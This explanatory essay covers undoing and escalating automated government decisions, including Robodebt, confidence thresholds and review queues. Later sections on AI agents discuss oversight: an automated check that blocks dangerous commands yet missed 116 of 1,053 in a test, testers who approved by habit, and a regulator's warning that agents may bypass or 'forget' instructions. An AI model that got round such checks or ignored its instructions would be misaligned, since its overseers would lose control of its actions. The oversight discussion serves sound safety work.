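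So the hold keeps 2.16 million in payments going to wrongly flagged people and 1.76 million going to others. The agency eventually repays what it wrongly withholds and can recover some of what it overpays, so the sums matter less than who can better do without the money in the meantime. The agency can bear its loss much more easily than a wrongly suspended recipient can. The 1.76 million is about 0.16% of the 1.08 billion it pays out a year, while the 2,700 withheld from her is a quarter of a year's benefit and may be all she has to live on.

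The hold could still cost the agency about 880,000 a year if it never recovers half of the 1.76 million. That would pay for 22,000 hours of officers' time at 40 an hour. The hold can also hurt some people who were rightly flagged. A man who hadn't realised he was overpaid will owe 630 more by the end, so the notice should let him stop the payments early.

These figures depend heavily on how many people clear themselves. In purely financial terms, the hold breaks even if 654 people do. With a notice as vague as the one that gave only a risk score, perhaps 300 would work out what to send, and the hold would spare them 810,000 at the same cost of 1.76 million.

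Doubling the hold to 42 days would mean paying out up to another 1.76 million. If only 100 more people cleared themselves in that time, the longer hold would spare them 270,000. It would be better to give extra time only to people who ask for it, for instance because a former employer is slow to send a payslip.

A hold is a bad idea when waiting does more harm than a mistake would. A bank that suspects someone has stolen a customer's card should block it immediately, because in 21 days the thief could empty the account.

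### Provisional and partial measures

When an agency can't wait any longer, it can choose a milder measure whose effects are easier to undo. If it withholds 180 a month instead of the full 900, a wrongly flagged recipient misses 540 over three months. She may have to borrow money, but she will probably keep her flat. If a recipient was entitled to nothing, the agency must try to recover the 2,160 it paid her over those months.

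Many other decisions have a milder version. A website can hide a post without deleting it. A bank can block transfers to one suspicious account and let the customer's rent payment go through as usual. An agency can record a suspected overpayment without passing it to a debt collector.

Provisional measures can drag on. A "temporary" suspension of three months does the same damage as a final one, and it may be harder to challenge if the law allows appeals only against final decisions. The agency could give every suspension an expiry date, so that the software restarts the payment after 30 days unless somebody has confirmed the decision. Delay would then cost the agency money, which would give its staff a reason to finish the case.

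### Records that let someone rebuild a case

To undo a decision properly, a reviewer has to find out what happened. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose keeping records for this purpose at every stage, from the choice to buy or build a system through any later investigation. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine whether a public body followed a proper process rather than the merits of the result.

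Their most useful advice is to record what actually happens. Written procedures often differ from what staff and software do, so a manual is poor evidence of how the agency handled a particular case. They also want records of what follows a decision, including any further processes it triggers.

For the woman with the 450, the agency would need the wage entry from the day of the decision, because the employer may have corrected it since. It would also need the versions of the software and wage rule it used, the notice it sent, her reply, and a list of everyone it told about the supposed overpayment. Without the version numbers, a reviewer might run her old file through the current software and learn only what the agency would decide today. If the agency had no list of whom it told, it could cancel the debt while a housing office continued to act on it.

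An agency could test its records with little effort by picking 20 old decisions at random each month and asking an officer who had no part in them to reconstruct each one. If the officer can reconstruct only 14, the agency probably can't explain about 30% of its decisions to a court or to the people concerned.

Cobbe and colleagues argue against storing everything, because it takes vast amounts of storage, reviewers can't find what they need, and detailed records about vulnerable people could do harm if they leaked. An agency therefore needs a date for deleting its records. A fair minimum would be to keep the evidence for as long as the agency can reopen the decision against the person. For example, if it can demand money back for six years, it should keep its copies of the person's payslips for that long rather than expect the person to have kept them.

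### Paying people back and reopening old cases

If the agency has already done harm, it should put the person back, as far as money can, in the position she would have been in otherwise. It owes the evicted woman her 2,700 in arrears, the interest and late fees she paid, and compensation for losing her home, though money is only a rough substitute for that. If the agency reported a debt to a credit bureau, it also has to correct that report.

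People would need receipts and patience to prove every cost, so many would never claim. A fixed sum that the agency pays automatically would reach more of them. At 50 for every week of wrongly withheld payments, the 400 people who miss 13 weeks would get 650 each, or 260,000 in total. A payment of 650 would be far too little for anyone who lost a home, so those people would still need a way to claim more. Each week of delay would cost the agency 20,000, which would give its managers a reason to look for mistakes sooner.

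When a faulty rule causes a mistake, the agency has to find everyone the rule affected. In the earlier example, software that misread late wages produced 300 wrong flags. Suppose the same rule also produced 500 correct flags, and the agency can tell them apart only by reopening the files.

The agency could invite all 800 people to apply for a correction, but those who have moved or given up wouldn't reply. Reviewing every file, at two hours each and 40 an hour, would cost 64,000 and take one officer most of a year. Cancelling all 800 debts would be immediate, but at an average overpayment of 600, the agency would give up 300,000 that 500 people owed. The best course is probably to immediately restore payments and stop collecting from all 800, then reopen the files one by one. That works only if the agency still has good enough evidence to decide the cases again. Otherwise, it may have to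 cancel all the debts, as Australia's government eventually did.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

In 2015, the Australian government started an automated scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a recipient's annual earnings from tax office records and spread them evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the earnings she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that she had under-reported and invited her to prove otherwise. If she failed to, it demanded the money.

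Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. For the other half she has no work, claims benefits, and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her annual earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$200 for each of those fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. The tax record and her reports are all accurate, so the apparent debt comes entirely from the averaging.

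Averaging does no harm to people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but almost no recipients who worked had completely stable earnings, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. That finding comes from Professor Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. Whiteford's article in The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, explains that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

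Robodebt shifted the work of investigating debts from the department to recipients, who had less power and fewer records. Previously, compliance officers talked to recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether anyone owed a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to contradict the department's figure, or the system would automatically raise a debt and possibly a 10% penalty, according to a text on the scheme republished by Self-Employed Australia. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says people often needed payslips and bank statements from years earlier, which the department had the power to obtain itself.

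A hold can't make up for a bad reason to suspect someone. Robodebt had a hold in a sense, since people could reply before the department raised a debt, but its evidence was so weak that silence proved very little. The example agency's hold has a milder version of the same flaw. If none of the 2,800 rightly flagged people clear themselves, 3,200 people remain after 21 days, and 400 of them, or 12.5%, did nothing wrong. This share is fairly low only because most flags were right. If just 800 of the 4,000 flags had been right, and two-thirds of the wrongly flagged people had cleared themselves, about 1,070 of the remaining 1,870 people would owe nothing.

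Correction took years. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. By the end of 2016, the public was criticising the scheme heavily, and the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it.

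Good records help an outside reviewer only if officials hand over the relevant ones, and the Ombudsman didn't have all the relevant information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It considered the admissible evidence too weak to refer either official for prosecution, and it cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

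Individual appeals didn't stop the Robodebt scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. His ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials set up a system to identify rulings with wider legal significance and alert senior staff to them.

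In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The government announced in November that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. This came about three years after the public outcry and five years after the first legal advice.

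When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), he wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and drop the rest. It also paid A$112 million to settle the case, including legal costs, which would have been less than A$300 each if shared equally among the 381,000.

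Evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants to seek more compensation. In September 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced that the government would pay them another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval, as well as legal and administrative costs. The new amount is more than four times the first settlement. People who paid false debts in 2016 waited about nine years for this offer.

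These payments could not undo the worst effects. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after learning of debts under the scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on claims for old debts. The scheme had reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, reopening payments that recipients had good reason to think were settled. A power to undo decisions can therefore also be used against the people it should protect. An agency should be able to correct an old mistake in someone's favour at any time, but its power to take money back should have a time limit.

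### Files, accounts and payments in the hands of AI agents

Robodebt could calculate a debt and demand payment. An AI agent is a program that can use tools to take a much wider range of actions, such as editing files, sending emails and making payments. It may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at the first.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, treats reversibility as one factor in how risky an agent is. An agent can move a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email sent to an outsider. Some actions, such as signing a contract, are also hard to undo because they create obligations. The framework recommends that a person approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance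 Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

A case study in the framework describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its computer support requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

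Dayos considers every action in the first group reversible, meaning that staff can correct errors without lasting damage. That seems too optimistic for decisions about access. If the agent lets the wrong employee into a folder of medical records, the company can remove her access two weeks later, but she will still know what she read. As with a stopped benefit, reversing the decision doesn't undo its effect.

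The example agency would face similar problems if it used an agent:

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an address | Restore the old one | A letter sent to a stranger | A history of changes to each file |
| Deleting a file | Restore a backup | Gaps, if the backup is old | Deletion only after 30 days |
| Paying 900 into the wrong account | Ask for it back | A loss, if the payee has spent it | Approval for new accounts |
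| Stopping a payment | Restart it and pay arrears | Debts, or a lost home | A hold |
| Emailing records to a landlord | Nothing works | The landlord has read them | Approval by a person |

Before the agent changes anything, it can produce a preview that lists its planned changes. The agency flags about 15 files per working day, so staff who saw 380 suspensions in a preview would know that something had gone wrong, even if each suspension looked plausible. Restoring last night's backup of the whole database would erase every correct change made since then along with the mistakes, which is why the suggestion in the table is to keep a history for each file.

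An agency that lets an agent make payments of up to 50 without approval also needs a daily spending limit, because the agent could still lose 500,000 in 10,000 small payments. Spending limits won't stop an agent from wrongly suspending benefits, since a suspension saves the agency money, so the agency also needs to limit the number of adverse changes. With a limit of 30 suspensions a day, a faulty rule that could affect 4,000 people overnight would affect 150 in its first working week.

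Any such limit should be built into the system, not just given to the agent as an instruction. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" its instructions, but it can't use a deletion tool it has no access to.

Irreversible actions by AI agents seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. It estimated that 0.8% of these actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

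A small share of actions can still affect a large share of tasks. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. But such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the true figure could be much lower. The study looked at each action in isolation, so it can't show how many tasks include an irreversible one.

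Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, classify the actions and found that Claude often overestimated human involvement. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test and review a change before releasing it. A benefits agency would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions, since sending letters about people's income is a large part of its work.

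The study also found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This is reasonable for actions that people can undo, but interrupting an agent after it has emailed a landlord, for example, is too late.

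### The risk of careless first decisions

If an agency can easily undo its mistakes, its staff may take less trouble to avoid them. A manager might expect most wrong flags to be corrected during the hold, and so set the software to flag files that look less suspicious. Suppose this raises the number of flags from 4,000 to 6,000, of which 3,300 are right and 2,700 are wrong. Two-thirds of the wrongly flagged people still clear themselves during the hold, but the other 900 don't, and miss a total of 2.43 million in payments.

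This is less than the 3.24 million that people lost before there was a hold, as the manager could truthfully say, but more than twice the 1.08 million they would lose if the agency had kept both the hold and its old standards. In return, the agency finds 500 more overpaid people, who together owe it about 300,000.

Robodebt is weak evidence that this happens. The department did rely on recipients to correct its figures, but officials had legal advice against averaging and went ahead anyway, so their main failing wasn't overconfidence in their ability to fix mistakes. The objection is still plausible, because people who don't bear the consequences of their mistakes generally have less reason to avoid them.

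The remedy is to make the agency compensate people for wrong suspensions. If it owes 50 for each week someone is wrongly suspended, lowering its standards raises its compensation bill from 260,000 to 585,000. The extra 325,000 is slightly more than the 300,000 it hoped to recover, so the change would lose money. A smaller weekly sum could leave the change profitable.

Making decisions harder to undo may make officials cautious in unhelpful ways. An official who could never recover a mistaken payment might refuse every doubtful application or delay it for months. If she could correct the decision later, she could start paying a new applicant now and check the remaining documents afterwards.

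Even full compensation wouldn't cover everyone the careless manager affects. The 1,800 people on the longer list of flags who clear themselves never miss a payment, so they get nothing. If each spends three hours finding payslips and filling in forms, they lose 5,400 hours in total, compared with 2,400 under the old standards.

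## When to pause a decision and send it to a person

The example agency's 21-day hold still leaves 3,200 flagged files, 400 of them about people who did nothing wrong. Some of those people have an explanation that doesn't fit any field on the form, and some never opened the letter. Most agencies don't have enough officers to read every file, so they have to decide in advance which cases the software may finish alone and which should pause until a person has looked at them.

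### What should trigger escalation

High stakes are the most obvious reason to involve a person. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) apply the reasoning of *Mathews v. Eldridge* to software in American unemployment offices. They argue that risk may vary more between uses of software within one benefits office than between whole fields. Software that turns a scanned form into text rarely changes anyone's result. At the other extreme, they cite an automated system in Michigan that falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, some of whom reported facing fines as high as $100,000.

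But a decision can have high stakes without being in doubt. If the example agency escalates every complete stop, an officer will spend as long on a man who wrote to say he has a new full-time job as on a woman who insists she has none.

Many models estimate how likely their own conclusions are to be right. The agency can use these estimates to pick out the least certain cases directly and send them to a person, without collecting more data. However, the estimates can be unreliable because they come from the same model that may be making the mistake.

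Unfamiliar cases therefore need their own trigger for human review. Suppose the agency trained its software before delivery apps began paying people by the day. The software might treat 25 small payments in a month as 25 undeclared jobs and rate it almost certain that the recipient is hiding income. A separate test could flag the case because no file in the training data had more than six payments a month. It would also flag harmless oddities, such as a recipient who is 97 years old.

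When records conflict, at least one of them is wrong or means something different than it appears to. Software can't always tell which by reprocessing them, but an officer can phone the employer to ask. The example agency would have to define this trigger narrowly, because a mismatch between declared and reported wages is a common reason for flagging a case. It could escalate only the conflicts that remain after the recipient has replied.

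Letting recipients ask for a person catches cases that every other test misses, where the sum is modest, the model's confidence is high and the file looks ordinary, but the recipient knows something that nobody recorded. It does little for people who don't know they can ask. Martin and colleagues also warn against letting people opt out of automation entirely. If many claimants refused even a software check for blank answers, the agency would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer. A right to ask for a person before an adverse decision takes effect is cheaper. If a tenth of the 4,000 flagged people used it and each review cost 40, the agency would spend 16,000 a year.

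Finally, an unusual pattern across many cases can reveal a fault that nobody could see in a single file. The agency then needs to stop the system that is producing those cases, rather than send them to officers one at a time.

### The confidence rule

An agency can calculate how confident the software should be before it decides a case alone. A model can abstain when it is uncertain, which engineers often call the reject option. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to work by Chow from 1957 and 1970.

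Let p be the probability that the software's decision is right, L the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, and e the share of cases that the reviewer gets wrong. The expected costs are:

software decides: (1 − p) × L

reviewer decides: c + e × L

The agency should escalate when the reviewer is cheaper, so when c + eL < (1 − p)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives:

escalate if p < 1 − e − c/L

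Suppose a review costs 40, including overheads, and a wrong decision costs the recipient three months' payments, or 2,700. Then c/L is about 1.5%. If the reviewer is never wrong, the agency should escalate every case in which the software is less than 98.5% confident. If the reviewer errs in 10% of cases, the threshold drops to 88.5%, because escalating a case adds risk when the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the software.

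This rule already accounts for the stakes. For a correction of 50, c/L is 80%, so even a perfect reviewer should see only cases in which the software is less than 20% confident. If a mistake would cost 27,000, perhaps because it leads to an eviction, the threshold is 99.9% for a perfect reviewer and 89.9% for one who errs in 10% of cases. At high stakes, the threshold therefore depends much more on the reviewer's error rate than on the cost of a review. The relevant error rate is the one for escalated cases, which are likely to be harder than average.

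The simple rule treats every mistake as equally serious, which could do real damage in a benefits agency. In the earlier example, officers who reviewed all 4,000 flags made 1,300 mistakes, an error rate of 32.5%. That puts the threshold at 66%. Since 70% of flags are right, the agency would conclude that it should act on a typical flag without review.

Having officers review the cases cuts the total cost by more than half. Without review, 1,200 people lose 2,700 each, a total of 3.24 million. With review, 300 people lose 2,700 each (810,000), the agency misses 1,000 overpayments of 600 each (600,000), and the reviews cost 160,000, a total of 1.57 million. The total is lower because most of the officers' mistakes are missed overpayments, which cost less per case.

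An agency that counts the two mistakes separately needs two thresholds. Assuming a perfect reviewer, the software could act on a flag without review if the probability of an overpayment is above 98.5%, and drop the flag without review if it is below 6.7%, since 6.7% of 600 is 40. Cases in between go to an officer.

### Honest confidence scores

All of this depends on the confidence scores being calibrated. Scores are calibrated if the software is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The risk score of 0.83 from the earlier example can't be read this way, because it may correspond to an 83% chance of an overpayment or to a 40% chance.

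Suppose the software reports 99% confidence for 1,000 flags. If that figure is accurate, about 10 of the flags are wrong. If the software is right only 90% of the time, 100 are wrong, and none of them are reviewed because their reported confidence is above the 98.5% threshold. Those 100 mistakes cost recipients 270,000, while reviewing all 1,000 files would have cost 40,000.

The overall error rate is enough for a quick check of the scores. Because 30% of the agency's flags are wrong, accurate scores for all its flags must average 70%. If most of them are close to 99%, something is wrong with the scores.

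A better check is to have officers examine some of the cases that the software scored as too certain to escalate, because reviewing only escalated cases would miss any mistakes in the rest. Martin and colleagues recommend regularly setting aside a random sample of a system's outputs for people to analyse, which they call "human alongside the loop". In a sample of 200 flags at the 98.5% threshold, the agency should expect about three mistakes. If it finds 20, it should stop relying on the scores.

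### Groups for whom confidence is misleading

Scores can be reliable on average but misleading for a particular group. Jones and colleagues studied this in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text where models were known to learn misleading cues. In one dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed or treated yet.

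In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more often, but it rose less, or fell, for the group on which each model was least accurate. When a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for that group and from 77% to 95% for the group with the next-lowest accuracy. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the group on which the model was least accurate. The model was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

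Suppose 400 of the example agency's flags concern people with several short jobs, and only 160 (40%) are right. The software is confident about 200 of the 400, but only 60 of those (30%) are right. The agency's officers then review the other 200, which include 100 wrong flags, while the software decides the cases of 140 wrongly flagged people.

Jones and colleagues also compared their models with an imaginary one that made as many right and wrong predictions as theirs but spread them randomly across the groups. The worst-served groups did substantially worse under the real models, so abstaining had favoured the groups the models already served well. A rise in average accuracy is therefore no evidence that escalation has helped everyone. The study can't show how common this problem is in practice, because Jones and colleagues chose the datasets for their misleading cues.

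The researchers had more success when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for each group. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. But this training requires knowing each person's group, and a benefits agency may not have that information.

Low confidence in predictions about a group can also harm that group. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), predictive uncertainty is concentrated in groups that are under-represented in the data, so abstention can widen existing gaps. In the version of abstention that the paper models, a person decides each uncertain case without seeing the software's prediction. Members of under-represented groups would therefore have their cases decided this way more often than others, whether the decisions turn out better or worse.

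One possible remedy is to control the error rate for each group separately. In Sydney Business Insights' *Fairness control for risky artificial intelligence decision making*, Bradley Rava, who teaches business analytics, describes FASI, a method he developed with colleagues. He imagines software that labels 100 of 1,000 defendants as criminals and is wrong about five of them, all from the same minority. If only 10 of the 100 people it labelled were from that minority, half of that group's labels would be wrong, compared with 5% of all the labels. FASI lets the software decide only where it can keep the error rate low for every group, and passes the other cases to a person.

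Rava says that the method works with any model, but that controlling errors this way isn't right for every situation. One drawback is that the software has to abstain more often for groups it judges less accurately. At an agency with too few officers, people in those groups would face long waits instead of wrong decisions. The agency should therefore track, for each group it can identify, the share of cases it escalates and the share of mistakes among the rest.

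### How a queue builds up

Every trigger adds to reviewers' workload. Suppose the example agency sends all its flags to two reviewers, who each review cases for six hours a day and spend 40 minutes on each one. Together they clear 18 cases a day. With 4,000 flags a year, about 16 arrive each working day, so the reviewers can keep up.

Then a manager lowers the standard for flagging cases, as in the earlier example, and the annual number rises to 6,000. Now 24 cases arrive each day, six more than the reviewers can clear. After 60 working days, 360 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait 20 working days for a decision. The reviewers are working as quickly and carefully as before, and the daily shortfall is small enough to overlook for the first few weeks.

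The queue is also harder to get rid of than to create:

| Change after day 60 | Cases cleared a day | Effect on the 360 waiting cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Six more every day |
| Reduce arrivals to 18 a day | 18 | Still 360, and a wait of 20 working days |
| Spend 30 minutes on each file | 24 | Still 360, and a wait of 15 working days |
| Add a third reviewer | 27 | Gone after 120 working days |
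| Add a third and a fourth reviewer | 36 | Gone after 30 working days |

The agency would do better to restore the old standard for flags, which would reduce the number of people under suspicion, than to cut the time per file or lower the confidence threshold. Managers will find both of those options tempting. Cutting the time per file costs nothing on paper, but it may make the reviewers worse at their job. Lowering the threshold would send reviewers fewer cases, but only because the software would make more of the doubtful decisions.

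Moving urgent cases to the front helps the people in them, but everyone else waits longer. If six of the 24 daily arrivals are urgent and reviewers see them at once, they can take only 12 other cases a day. The 360 people already waiting would then take 30 working days to clear instead of 20. That may well be worthwhile if the urgent cases involve people about to lose their homes.

### Who waits, and what happens to them meanwhile

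In GovInsider's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, the AI specialist Roney Lima do Nascimento argues that this kind of system creates a fast lane for cases the model recognises and a slow lane for everyone else. The slow lane fills with people who have varying incomes, mixed documents or non-standard addresses, or who write in a language variety the model handles badly. These people may already find government the hardest to deal with. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, since cases go to the queue because they are unusual.

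Average and median waiting times can hide delays for unusual cases. Suppose everyone used to wait five working days, and the agency now decides 80% of cases at once while the other 20%, the unusual ones, wait 20 days. The average wait has fallen to four days and the median to zero, but the unusual cases take four times as long.

Lima do Nascimento would have agencies track six things from the first day:

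- the share of cases referred to a person, broken down by type of case, language, region and, where the law allows, characteristics such as ethnicity;
- the time until a person takes meaningful action, including the slowest tenth of cases and the oldest one;
- the number of open cases per qualified reviewer, compared with how many arrive and how many get finished;
- what happens to people while they wait;
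- how often reviewers change the automated result;
- how many people give up or come back with the same problem.

His fourth measure matters most to the person in the queue. Twenty working days is four weeks, and a recipient whose payments have stopped will probably miss 900 before anyone opens her file. While her case is pending, she goes without the money just as she would after a refusal. If she also has 30 days to appeal, she will have two days left by the end of the four weeks.

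He therefore proposes that the agency normally pause adverse consequences until the review is done. Payments would continue, deadlines would stop running and applications would not expire. The case for this is even stronger than for the 21-day hold, because here the agency has already admitted that it doesn't know the answer. Paying people while they wait also gives the agency a reason to hire a third reviewer.

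The exception is public safety. If medical records suggest that a bus driver has begun to have seizures, the licensing authority should suspend his licence immediately rather than let him carry passengers for another four weeks while his case waits in the queue. It should then put his case at the front and have a doctor examine the evidence within a day or two. The suspension would cover only what the danger requires, so he could keep working in the depot. Saving public money doesn't qualify, because the exception would then cover every benefits case.

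Pausing adverse effects doesn't help a new applicant, who has no payments to continue. Martin and colleagues report that American unemployment offices paid 97% of applications on time before the COVID-19 pandemic, but under 60% when claims surged. Delays can therefore grow when people most need the money. An agency could start provisional payments automatically once an applicant has waited longer than a set time.

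### Three confidence bands in Gipuzkoa

The provincial council of Gipuzkoa, in Spain's Basque region, uses confidence levels to route incoming documents. Kum reports in *Spanish local body turns to AI* that the council receives more than 1.6 million requests, official communications and technical documents a year. Staff had to classify as many as 100,000 of them by hand, which took 8,300 working hours, about five minutes each. Around 8% went wrong or needed reassigning.

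The council and IZFE, a public IT company, developed a system called ERREKA, which went into use in October 2025. It sorts each document into one of three bands:

| Confidence | What happens |
|---|---|
| High | The system sends the document to a department automatically |
| Medium | An employee approves the suggested department with one click |
| Low | An employee classifies the document by hand, as before |

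Before the launch, the developers ran the system alongside the normal process for seven months and more than 19,000 entries, so its mistakes in that period affected nobody. Kum puts its overall accuracy since then at 93.4%, with nearly 80% of entries classified automatically. If the old error rate of 8% is comparable, errors have fallen only slightly, to 6.6%, and most of the benefit is in saved staff time.

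Confidence bands suit this task because a mistake is usually quick to fix. If checking a document takes five minutes and redirecting a misplaced one takes 15, the confidence rule gives a threshold of 67% for an employee who makes no mistakes, far below the 98.5% for stopping someone's income. But if a recipient's reply to a notice about her payments spends three weeks in the roads department, the council may treat her as if she never answered. It would be sensible to have an employee check any document that mentions a deadline or a payment, whatever the confidence.

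The council can't tell from the overall accuracy figure whether the bands work. It would need the error rate in each band, especially the high one, where no employee sees the document first. A high rate of automation isn't a good sign in itself either. The Catalan city of Girona automatically classifies and assigns 86% of the general requests it receives online, according to AOC's *Girona uses artificial intelligence to automatically classify generic instances*, but a system could reach 100% by never marking a case as uncertain.

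The concern in the medium band is instead that an employee who has correctly clicked "approve" 40 times in a row has little reason to read the next document closely.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Programmers who work with AI agents face the same problem many times a day. Claude Code, for example, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

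Most commands are safe and even a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents. They are evidently willing to disagree when the question is worth thinking about, though they may reject many plans as unhelpful rather than dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests.

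Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by having a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

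The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome of the comparison, because it published the results while announcing that the automated check would become the default on several of its subscription plans. Still, these limitations don't easily explain such a large difference, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people approve by habit.

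Adding a tired person to the automated check would have made very little difference. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic's remedy is to ask people less often. The automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission each time. The check should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

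This is escalation with a better choice of cases, and it has the same risk as any confidence threshold. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a user who has come to rely on it may not be looking when it misses another. For the example agency, the results are a reason not to ask an officer to approve every step an agent takes on a file. She could instead approve a plan for the whole file at the start, and later approve any step that stops a payment or sends a letter.

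### Stopping the whole system

A reviewer who sees one strange flag will correct it and open the next file. If 30 colleagues do the same, they may repair 30 cases without anyone realising that the software has a fault. Someone must track the total number of corrections and have the authority to stop the system.

The simplest signal for a pause is the number of flags in a day. The example agency expects about 16. If flags arrive independently, the number will usually be between about 12 and 20, and a day with more than 28 would be rare enough to justify a pause. In practice, flags bunch together because employers report wages at the end of the month, so the agency should compare each day's number with the numbers from the same point in earlier months.

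A fault that affects few people may not show up in the totals. Suppose a payroll company changes its date format and the software wrongly flags 10 of its workers a week. The weekly total rises from 80 to 90, which is within normal variation. But flags for that company rise from one to 11, which would be obvious in a list sorted by employer. The agency should break its counts down by employer, district and rule.

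A fault can also make flags less accurate without increasing their number. Martin and colleagues note that AI systems tend to get worse as conditions change, and support monitoring with set thresholds for review. If the agency checks 100 random flags a month, it should expect about 30 to be wrong, give or take five. A month with 45 wrong flags is very unlikely to be due to chance.

How long cases wait can be another signal. GovInsider's contributor recommends deciding, before the system goes into use, how long a case may wait and what will trigger adding staff, changing the threshold or pausing the automation. With 24 arrivals a day and two reviewers, a limit of 10 working days would be reached on day 30, when 180 cases are waiting, rather than after the queue has grown to 360.

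"Stopping the system" has to mean stopping only its adverse decisions. If the agency switched off everything, it might halt payments to all 100,000 recipients, which would be worse than almost any fault in the flags. Payments and approvals should continue while officers suspend new deductions, put recent ones on hold and look for the cause. The person who can order this shouldn't have a bonus that depends on recovered money, and the agency should restart deductions only after a new sample of flags has an acceptable error rate.

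False alarms are a reason not to set these limits too tightly, since staff will start to ignore an alarm that goes off every week. But a single false alarm does little harm, because a day's pause delays about 11 correct flags and the agency can still recover nearly all of that money later.

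## What the law gives people a right to

The example agency could choose to keep paying people while an officer reviews their files, but whether it must do so depends on where it is and which law applies. Laws on automated decisions differ most on whether a person must review a decision before it takes effect or only afterwards, and few deal with undoing the effects.

### Five questions under Article 22

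In the European Union, lawyers usually start with Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A lawyer would ask five questions about the example agency if it were in an EU country.

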